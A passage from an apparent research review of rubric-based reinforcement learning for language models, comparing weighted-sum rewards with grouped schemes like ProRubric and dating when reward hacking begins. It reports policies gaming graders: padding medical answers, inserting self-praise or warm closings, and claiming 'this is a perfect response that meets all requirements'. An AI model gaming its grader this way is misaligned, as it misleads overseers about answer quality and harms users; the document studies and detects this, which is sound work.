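The researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the rubric weight. The overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the panel's choices with and without the rubric matched on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% in the original analysis. Mahmoud and colleagues see this as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. That balance may explain the higher match rate, but it can't explain the smaller fall in the rating, which must come from the prompts because the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics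 and the rubric-free judges never saw them.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They say the natural next experiments are to reweight the criteria and to add criteria that target specific faults.

### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports experiments that change the reward directly. For each version of the reward, the researchers trained three Qwen3-4B policies on medical rubrics. The rubrics typically contain 20 to 30 criteria, and the model Doubao-mini graded answers against them during training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the trained policies' answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user.

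When the reward was the usual weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell similarly for an 8-billion-parameter policy, from 62.5 to 29.5. The same judge scored both measures on the same kind of answers, so the opposite changes must come from what the criteria measure. Two judges that were not shown a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided, although they disagreed with each other about science. The size of the fall in appropriateness depends on the judge, and it was only 8 points when scored by Doubao-lite, which was more lenient.

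One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. Under the first criterion, an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. Under the second, the response should ask for the information needed to judge the urgency or give advice for each likely situation.

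### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

The researchers blame the weighted sum because it lets criteria *compensate* for one another. A response can miss the most important criterion and earn the points back on others. In an invented example, a medical rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 5 points for each of 18 other criteria, three of which concern related urgent advice.

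| | Available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to seek emergency care | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three related pieces of urgent advice | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Fifteen other criteria | 75 | 15 | 35 |
| **Weighted sum** | **100** | **40** | **50** |

Answer B never tells the user to go to hospital, but it scores higher because it meets four more of the minor criteria. The grader judged every criterion correctly for both answers, yet training favors B if they appear in the same GRPO group.

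The difficulty of meeting a criterion matters as well as the points it earns. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while reminding someone to drink water takes almost none. If both earn similar points, the policy can raise its expected reward more easily by adding the reminder.

The researchers tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. They compared the weighted sum with the same criteria arranged in groups whose criteria must all be met, and with their own method, ProRubric.

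| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a bare mention of an item raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by less than 1, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The drop from the deletion was also small under both alternatives, so neither penalizes omitting the key recommendation very strongly. The table can't show whether the grader was right to give credit for a bare mention. Some criteria ask only for a mention, but others ask for an explanation, and crediting a bare mention under those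 would be a grading error.

ProRubric has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups before training. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold. With *W<sub>k</sub>* for the total weight of group *k*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 if the response complies with criterion *i* and 0 if not, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

In the invented case, suppose the four criteria about urgent care form one group worth 25 points, and the other 15 form three more groups worth 25 points each. Answer A completes the urgent-care group and earns 25 points. Answer B earns nothing if its seven minor criteria are spread over the other groups without completing any. But if five of them complete one group, B also earns 25 points and ties with A. ProRubric therefore limits compensation between criteria but doesn't eliminate it, because the group scores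 are still added together.

Grouping also changes how many points each criterion adds. Under the sum, the emergency referral always adds 10 points. In the group, it adds 25 if the other three criteria are met and nothing otherwise. If the policy meets each of those three half the time, independently, the referral adds about 3 points on average. If it meets each 90% of the time, the referral adds about 18. So training may at first reward a weak policy less for learning the referral than it would under the sum.

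ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition under which the group earns nothing. One training prompt came from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The generator sorted the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups covering emergency recognition, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The emergency group earns nothing if the response presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains.

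### Changing one part of the reward at a time

The researchers then trained policies with many versions of the reward. Each figure is an average of three policies, except the figure for the untrained model. Appropriateness typically varied by 1 to 4 points between policies trained in the same way.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
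| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
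| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Length may be part of the explanation, since the weighted-sum policy wrote almost four times as much as the untrained model. Halving the response limit shortened its answers by 42% but barely changed appropriateness. The shortened answers, at 6,800 characters, were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen at that model's length. But ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters and scored almost 10 points higher, so length alone can't explain the difference.

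The KL penalty restored appropriateness under the weighted sum only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the gain in coverage. It worked better with ProRubric. With a penalty of 0.01, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum reached 27.9 and 27.7.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and penalized needless tests, but this didn't help. The simplest account of compensation doesn't easily explain that result, because in the invented case, tripling the weight of the emergency referral would put Answer A ahead by 60 points to 50. The real policy may have failed in a different way, for example by including the referral where it was easy to miss.

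By contrast, every change to how the criteria combine helped. Grouping them without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Having the grader read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7, about as much as ProRubric. Both results held for the larger policy. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, the grouped criteria also did better than the weighted sum, by 22.4 to 14.4. ProRubric scored 20.3 and the untrained model 33.7.

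Partial credit for each group of criteria worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so strictness doesn't seem to be the important factor. Merging all the criteria into a single group reduced coverage without changing appropriateness. In about two-thirds of that policy's GRPO groups, every response received the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from them.

The medical policy that scored highest on appropriateness was trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate responses published with the training rubrics, each the best of six by rubric score. This policy scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and roughly matched ProRubric on HealthBench. It did worse on some tests outside its training, including a medical exam. The result shows that the training data is unlikely to have caused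 the collapse, and that choosing responses by rubric score can be harmless when each is only the best of six.

### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of it to adding the criterion scores into a total. Comparing the same judges' verdicts with and without a rubric can't distinguish between these explanations, because either fault would make the verdicts differ.

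ProRubric's own result can't isolate the effect of the sum either, because its failure clauses add requirements as well as regrouping the old ones. Holistic scoring has a similar problem, since a grader that gives one overall score may mark an answer down for faults that no criterion mentions. Grouping the criteria with their original wording is the cleanest test, and its result supports a causal role for the sum. But grouping also changes the kind of verdict the grader gives, and a grader that must find every item in a group may be harder to fool than one that checks each item separately. Some of the 8.9 points could therefore come from fewer grading errors.

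The fever example fits the other explanation better. The physicians' criterion requires a referral that isn't buried, but a rubric that checks only whether the referral is present would give credit for it wherever it appears. The response would then meet the rubric's criterion as written, so there would be nothing to compensate for.

The researchers also tested a missing criterion directly by adding one item to every rubric that required the response to answer what was asked, stay within scope and suit the user.

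| Appropriateness | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion to the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. It also helped the other two rewards by 6 to 7 points, so neither remedy made the other redundant. The new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so it should improve that score. The researchers also gave it an unusually large weight, equal to the average weight of a ProRubric group, so it makes up between a sixth and a third of the new total. Even with both remedies, the policies stayed at least 10 points below the untrained model.

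Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found more direct evidence in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that a policy gives up some written criteria to score higher on others. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and sorted the criteria into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. The total reward kept rising, but the score on conciseness criteria fell steadily. These criteria were already in the rubrics, and the decline appeared in the training grader's own scores, so it can be explained without a missing criterion or mistaken credit.

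They then standardized each dimension's scores within a GRPO group before averaging the dimensions, so that a dimension with many heavily weighted criteria couldn't dominate. Late in training, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge, from 67.4% to 72.5%. The total rubric reward was almost the same as with the ordinary sum, so it didn't reflect the difference in quality. Averaging the dimensions without standardizing them lowered the win rate to 64.8%, because the dimensions with the widest range of scores then dominated.

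Xia and colleagues also looked for what the rubrics omit. Most prompts had criteria from only two to five dimensions. Training on a general reward model's preference scores alone gave a win rate of 77.1% on Arena-Hard, well above any of the rubric-only versions. Adding to the rubric only the part of those scores that the rubric dimensions couldn't predict raised the win rate to 79.6%. The preference scores evidently contained useful information that the rubrics lacked. But Arena-Hard also compares whole responses, which may favor a policy trained on whole-response preferences.

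In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria fixed and changed how they depend on one another. For example, a response shouldn't earn full credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong, even if the grader correctly finds that it cites evidence. Their method reduces the credit for a criterion when one it depends on probably fails. If the grader thinks a strong prerequisite has a 50% chance of holding, the dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit. On 500 HealthBench prompts, this soft reduction scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum. A hard rule that removed all the credit, so that one wrong verdict on a prerequisite cancels every credit that depends on it, scored 54.6. These are rubric scores, so they don't show whether a physician would prefer the answers.

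*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to the weighted sum for models that answer questions about images. Its reward drops to zero if a response fails an essential criterion. The policies improved, but the researchers changed several other parts of the reward at the same time, so the results don't isolate the effect of this rule.

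*RubricArmor* tests the opposite remedy, keeping a plain average and repairing the criteria. One model writes a bad response that meets the current rubric, a second confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. In the Paris example, the revised rubric also checks where France's capital lies. The researchers trained three policies on about 2,000 prompts and scored each on five measures. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one test, so the benefit came from better criteria, not a longer list. Omissions therefore matter even when the average stays in place. The published comparison covers only the finished policies, so it is unclear whether the repairs prevent a late decline.

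The evidence supports both explanations. The grouping experiment shows that the sum contributes to the loss in medicine, and the added criterion shows that gaps in the rubric also contribute. Nobody has yet fully separated these effects from grading errors. Doing so would require repeating the grouping experiment with a grader that makes few errors.

### Why writing improved

ProRubric also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare domains, it had DeepSeek-V4-Pro apply the same four criteria to 200 prompts in each. The criteria are whether a response deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how much editing the untrained model's answers raised the weighted-sum reward.

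| Domain | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Agreement fell most in medicine, where a bare mention raised the reward most. Science criteria often require a step in a derivation, which a mention can't supply, and 195 of 300 edits that added a mention left the reward unchanged. But adding correct, unrequested material still raised the reward, and the science policy's answers became less focused. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered only about 3 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the wording of the criteria mattered more in science than in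 medicine.

Users sometimes want a broad answer. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions that rewards wide coverage, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9) because it tended to summarize the main approaches and leave out rare ones.

The writing domain doesn't fit the explanation. Unrequested material earned more reward there than in dialogue, and adding it made answers fail the criterion on unhelpful or repeated material more often than in any other domain. Yet the weighted-sum policy improved by 16 points, and two judges without a rubric preferred it to the untrained model in more than 98% of the pairs they decided. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it separately, but they leave the question open. The domains differ in both tasks and rubrics. Science rubrics average 7.5 criteria,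 some with negative weights, while the others average 27 to 32, all with positive weights. With only four domains, the researchers can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the rubrics and how much from the tasks.

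## When in training does the divergence appear?

In an ordinary training run, it's hard to say when the policy starts exploiting the grader's mistakes, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will learn to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deliberately adding a mistake to a grader, a setup they call CHERRL.

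### A grader with a known bias

CHERRL has two judges, both running the language model Qwen3.5-27B. One scores each response against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The other looks only for a particular feature, such as a passage in which the response praises itself. The training reward is

$$J=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where *J*<sub>clean</sub> is the rubric score and *b* is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on *J* with GRPO. The researchers log *J*<sub>clean</sub> separately and use it as the gold judgment. It is still a language model's score, but when two of the authors graded responses from 24 training steps themselves, their scores differed from it by only 0.095 on average.

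The bonus is the only difference between the two scores, so the proxy–gold gap is always half the share of responses that have the feature. A gap of 0.10 means one response in five has it.

The researchers tried four biases on both an instruction-following task, with prompts from the VerInstruct dataset, and a health question task, with prompts from HealthBench. The lexical bias rewards certain wording, such as forms of "empower" in the first task and closings like "feel free" in the second. The tone bias rewards warm or reassuring closing phrases, the self-praise bias rewards praise for the response itself, and the format bias rewards a three-part structure.

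To find when the divergence begins, the researchers track five-step averages of the gap and of the share of top-scoring responses (those with a reward of at least 0.99) that contain the shortcut. The onset is the first step at which both averages reach their thresholds. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the researchers combine three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They report the most common of the 12 resulting onsets, along with the earliest and latest.

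| Task | Bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The other two runs, with the tone bias on instructions and the format bias on health questions, showed no exploitation, and the proxy and clean scores stayed close throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features are so rare in their tasks that the policy would have needed much longer to discover them.

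In training on health questions, the bias that the policy began to exploit last did the most damage. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without any bias. It scored 44.4 with the lexical bias and 43.2 with the tone bias, both of which it began to exploit before step 100. It scored 36.1 with the self-praise bias, which it didn't exploit until step 460. Self-praise also led to the lowest score among the policies trained on instructions.

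### Why some shortcuts appear early

The researchers explain the different onsets by whether a shortcut tended to accompany good or bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. The last column of the table shows this association, where a good answer is one with a clean score above 0.5.

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses in that period, 400 good and 600 bad. It praises itself in 20 of the good ones and 54 of the bad ones. The odds of self-praise are 20 to 380 among good responses and 54 to 546 among bad ones, so the odds ratio is

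$$\frac{20/380}{54/546}\approx 0.53$$

These numbers are invented, but the result matches the ratio for self-praise on instructions. A ratio of 1 means the shortcut is equally common in good and bad answers. Below 1, it's more common in bad ones, so training that favors good answers also discourages the shortcut. Above 1, training reinforces the shortcut along with whatever made the answers good. Wang and colleagues use the term *discoverability* for how soon the policy finds a bias, and argue that a higher odds ratio makes a bias more discoverable.

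The two self-praise runs fit this well, with the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. The rest of the evidence is weaker, because there are only six runs and the shortcut with the highest ratio had only the third-earliest onset. The researchers repeated two runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5 and report that the relationship still holds, but their figures contradict this. With the smaller bonus, the format shortcut had a higher ratio than the lexical shortcut on health questions (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). With the larger bonus, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and the onsets were at steps 262 and 70.

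The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a shortcut is. It would be the same if the policy praised itself a hundred times less often in both good and bad answers. But GRPO can only reinforce a feature that appears in at least one response in a group. If one response in 100 has the feature and the policy writes eight per prompt, about 8% of groups contain an example. If one response in 10,000 has it, fewer than one group in 1,000 contains an example. The researchers attribute the two runs without exploitation to this rarity, which may also explain some of the delay in the self-praise runs.

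### How fast a shortcut spreads

Wang and colleagues call how quickly the policy uses a bias, once it has found it, *exploitability*. In five of the six runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. On health questions, the lexical shortcut went from 20% of responses to 60% in 18 steps. The exception was the format bias on instructions, where the shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

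The likely reason is that the format is hard for a small model to write. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the lexical bias in 100% of attempts, the tone in 98.7% and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%.

This difficulty also affects the measured onset, because the rule records an onset only once the shortcut is fairly common. The format shortcut had reached 20% by step 171, but its recorded onset is step 301. A shortcut that the policy finds early but can't easily produce will look like one it found late, so the rule doesn't fully separate discoverability from exploitability.

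The size of the bonus raises a similar problem. Increasing it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the format bias's onset from step 316 to step 262. But a larger bonus also produces a larger gap when the same share of responses has the feature. To reach a gap of 0.10, a third of responses must have the feature with a bonus of 0.3, but only a tenth with a bonus of 1.0. If the thresholds stayed the same, the onset would move even if the policy behaved identically. The format shortcut's frequency reached 20% at about step 170 with all three bonuses, which suggests that this is what happened. The lexical shortcut on health questions did spread sooner as the bonus increased, reaching 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80.

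### Widening, peak and loss

CHERRL dates the onset to the step at which the gap between the proxy and gold scores has clearly begun to widen. Other studies date the divergence from the peak of the gold score, or note when the gold score falls below its starting level. If the proxy score keeps rising, the gap must already be widening when the gold score peaks, and the gold score can fall below its starting level only after that. These events may be far apart. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gap opened well before the gold score fell.

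In ordinary runs, the gap may have no clear onset. CHERRL's policy rarely used the shortcuts at first, but an ordinary grader makes mistakes even on the untrained policy's answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak grader, the panel rejected over a third of the new credit at the first checkpoint, step 25, so the gap was probably widening almost from the start, while the policy was still improving.

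The peak of the gold score is easier to date. The table gives the peaks from ordinary runs and the number of responses the policy had generated by each peak.

| Run | Gold judgment | Steps between checkpoints | Highest gold score | Responses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine, 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | Near step 240 | About 246,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, science, 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | Near step 200 | About 205,000 |
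| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine, 7B | Panel of three models | 25 | Step 250 | About 512,000 |
| The same run | GPT-4.1 on HealthBench | 50 | Step 200 | About 410,000 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine, 4B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro on physicians' criteria | 50 | Before training | 0 |

In the last run, the average appropriateness score across three policies fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint, at step 50, and ended at 23.8 after 300 steps. More than 60% of the total decline therefore came in the first sixth of training. The score may have risen briefly before step 50, but we can't tell without an earlier checkpoint.

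This policy had therefore fallen below its starting level by step 50. The policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained never did so on either gold score in the table, because its late decline was much smaller than its earlier gain. Judges without a rubric compared only the final checkpoint with the untrained model, so their lower ratings can't show when that loss occurred.

### Why step counts don't compare

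The number of responses per training step varies between studies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses 64 prompts per step with eight responses each, so 50 steps amount to 25,600 responses. Yang and colleagues say that 600 steps cover the training data about 1.3 times. Their science dataset has 29,418 prompts, which implies about 64 prompts per step, or 1,024 responses at 16 per prompt. The table assumes the same batch size for their medical run. The settings published by Mahmoud and colleagues imply 128 prompts and 2,048 responses per step, which fits the length of their medical run. Wang and colleagues report no batch size, so their onsets can't be converted from steps to responses.

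The peaks at steps 200 to 250 are close together in steps, but one group's policy had written about twice as many responses as the other's by then. Counted in responses, the early fall in appropriateness stands out even more, because it came after at most an eighth as many responses as any other policy needed to reach its peak. For comparison, the two preference models of Bai and colleagues began to disagree after about 150,000 samples.

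However, the number of responses doesn't determine how far a policy moves. Mahmoud and colleagues used a learning rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁶ in the other two studies, so their policy could change more with each update. They also applied a small KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves, while the runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had none. KL distance from the starting policy would be a better common scale, but the studies would have to publish it at each checkpoint.

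Judging by its batch size, the science policy of Yang and colleagues had seen only about 44% of the training prompts by step 200, each once. Its gold score therefore began to fall before it had trained on any prompt twice, so repeated practice on particular prompts can't have started the decline. This is consistent with the researchers' view that the policy learns habits that satisfy generic criteria, such as "well-organized", which recur across many rubrics. By contrast, the medical policy of Mahmoud and colleagues had been through its data about twice when its HealthBench score peaked.

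The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can locate a peak. One policy, with checkpoints every 50 steps, scored highest at step 200, so its true peak could be anywhere between steps 150 and 250. Noise adds uncertainty when the curve is flat. The policy's HealthBench score was almost the same at steps 200 and 250, so a different sample of prompts could easily have moved the peak.

The choice of gold judgment matters at least as much as any of these settings. Measured by coverage alone, the model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had improved after 300 steps. The starting level probably matters too. That model scored above 50 on appropriateness before training, while the medical policies of Mahmoud and colleagues started at about 25 on the panel's score and had more room to improve before any harm could outweigh the gains.

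Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* replaced the weighted sum with ProRubric, which groups the criteria, and kept the optimizer, batch size and judge the same. With ProRubric, appropriateness fell only to 50.3 by step 50 and ended at 35.3. About a quarter of that decline came in the first 50 steps, compared with more than 60% under the weighted sum. At every checkpoint, all three ProRubric policies scored higher than all three weighted-sum policies. The form of the reward can therefore change the timing of a decline as well as its size.

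Rubric Dropout, by contrast, didn't change when the peak occurred. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, the 8-billion-parameter policies peaked near step 200 both with and without it.

The effect of policy size on timing is unclear. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak medical grader, the panel's score was highest at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. But step 400 was the last checkpoint for the 32-billion policy, so that policy's score may not have peaked yet.

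### Finding the peak without a better judge

The peak was not visible in the proxy score in any of these runs. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the grader's score was highest at the final checkpoint or the one before it, whether or not the policy was still improving. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest proxy score will therefore tend to keep one from after the peak.

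Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning in the policy's own probabilities instead. Their measure, the *self-internalization gap*, compares how the policy behaves with and without the rubric in its instructions. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's system prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and how probable it finds the same response without it. Writing ℓ for the average log-probability per token, *x* for the prompt, *C* for its rubric and *y* for the response, the measure is

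$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

In an invented example, a response has an average log-probability of −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The difference, Δ, is −0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as likely without the rubric. Δ rises towards zero as the policy learns to give the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

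Under the weak grader, Δ rose until about the middle of training and then leveled off or fell, while under the strong grader it rose until the end. Within each of the four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. For the medical policies trained with the weak grader, Δ and the panel's score peaked at the same checkpoint in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and Δ peaked 75 steps before the panel's score in the 32-billion-parameter model. Choosing a checkpoint by Δ would have lowered these three policies' panel scores by at most 0.13 points from their peaks, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the grader's score.

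Δ could also rise for the wrong reason, if the answers the policy writes with the rubric got worse until they resembled the ones it writes without the rubric. The researchers ruled this out for the weak-grader runs by having the panel score the answers written with the rubric. In medicine, these scored between 75% and 83% throughout training, about twice the policy's highest score without the rubric. Even the untrained model scored 75% with the rubric.

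The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly over a run. A margin of 100 steps is also wide for a medical run of only 475 steps. A developer can recognize the peak only after Δ has stopped rising for a while, so using it still means training past the best checkpoint and going back.

A more basic limitation is that Δ measures closeness to the rubric, so it misses faults the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, Δ kept rising to the last checkpoint. A developer relying on it would have kept training, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

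Wang and colleagues tried to find the onset from the policy's outputs. They gave a language-model agent the training logs of the six CHERRL runs with exploitation, including prompts, responses, rubrics and the proxy score but not the clean score or the name of the bias. The agent compared early responses with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, measured how common it was at different steps, then narrowed down when it began to spread. The best version of the agent dated the onset to within 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run. Most of its error came from the slowly spreading format bias, whose onset it placed at step 383, later than the recorded onset but within the range of the 12 candidates.

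A simpler monitor, which judged three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing them over time, missed the onset in three of the six runs, both with and without the proxy score. Signing off with "feel free to ask" looks harmless in a single response and becomes suspicious only when nearly every response does it. The agent, however, had the complete log, so it could identify the established habit before searching for when it began. CHERRL's shortcuts also leave visible traces in the text. An ordinary grader's mistakes, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response meets only one part, may be much harder to spot this way.

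## Which features of the responses do graders credit and better judges reject?

One of the most common mistakes automatic graders make is giving full credit when a response meets only part of a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found this when they sorted 53,447 cases from their four main training runs in which the training grader had marked a criterion as met and all three panel members had disagreed.

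### Partly met criteria

To classify the wrong credits, GPT-5.4 first read the criterion, the grader's reason for accepting it and the panel members' reasons for rejecting it, then wrote one sentence about the grader's mistake in each case. The researchers instructed it to leave out the subject matter and describe only the requirement the grader had failed to enforce. They clustered these sentences into three main types with six subtypes. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano then assigned each case to a subtype, or to "other" if none fit.

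In 36.0% of the cases, the response met only part of the criterion. In another 34.6%, the grader credited the response for something it only implied or left out. The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches, where the response was on the right subject but didn't make the required point. The table gives an invented response for each subtype. Four of them address a criterion, adapted from the training rubrics, that requires the response to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

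| Type | What the grader overlooked | Share | Invented response that earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met | One of the required points is missing | 32.9% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| Partly met | The list is too short | 3.1% | Two symptoms, where the criterion asks for three |
| Implied | The response never makes the claim | 17.9% | "Blood tests can suggest anemia because the body holds more fluid." |
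| Implied | The reason or qualifier is missing | 16.6% | "See your doctor", where the criterion also asks why |
| Imprecise | The response makes a related but different point | 8.3% | "Pregnancy often causes iron deficiency." |
| Imprecise | Only the topic matches | 21.1% | "Blood changes in many ways during pregnancy." |

The graders made the most common of these mistakes even though their prompt explicitly told them to reject a criterion if the response failed any part of it. The only exception was for examples introduced by words such as "including", which the response didn't all have to cover. The panel members had the same prompt and applied it more strictly, so clearer wording alone probably wouldn't solve the problem.

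The mix of mistakes barely changed during training or between medicine and science. It was also nearly the same for both graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general weaknesses of rubric grading, not of one model.

A stable mix also suggests that the policies didn't come to specialize in one kind of mistake. But the taxonomy describes the grader's reasoning, not the policy's text. Because GPT-5.4 left out the subject matter, a policy could move from incomplete explanations to empty boilerplate without changing the mix.

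The subtypes also overlap. If a criterion requires a recommendation and the reason for it, a response that omits the reason could fit either the first or the fourth row of the table. Mahmoud and colleagues report no human check of the sorting. The general finding that graders accept less than a criterion requires is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Claims that the answer meets the criteria

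Some policies learn to claim that an answer is complete instead of completing it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, using a language model to check each response against a rubric. In early runs, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The reward was 1 if the grader marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise, so a remark that changed one doubtful verdict could raise the reward from 0 to 1.

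The researchers responded by training the grader on verdicts from human experts. This raised its agreement with human verdicts on held-out responses from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric. The response had to be free of odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluations, and it had to be complete, without breaking off in the last sentence.

When He and colleagues left out these two criteria, the policy again tended to produce artifacts or overlong responses. They describe this comparison only in general terms, so the size of the effect is unknown.

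Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, counted such claims and estimated how much reward they earned. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on science prompts with Qwen3-32B as the grader, which returned a yes or no for each criterion without giving reasons. Before reinforcement learning, they prepared the policies in one of two ways:

- **Imitation.** A larger model saw the rubric and wrote answers intended to maximize the score. The policy then learned to reproduce these answers.
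- **On-policy distillation.** The policy wrote its own answers. At each word or word fragment, it learned to match the probabilities that the larger model, which could see the rubric, gave to the possible next ones.

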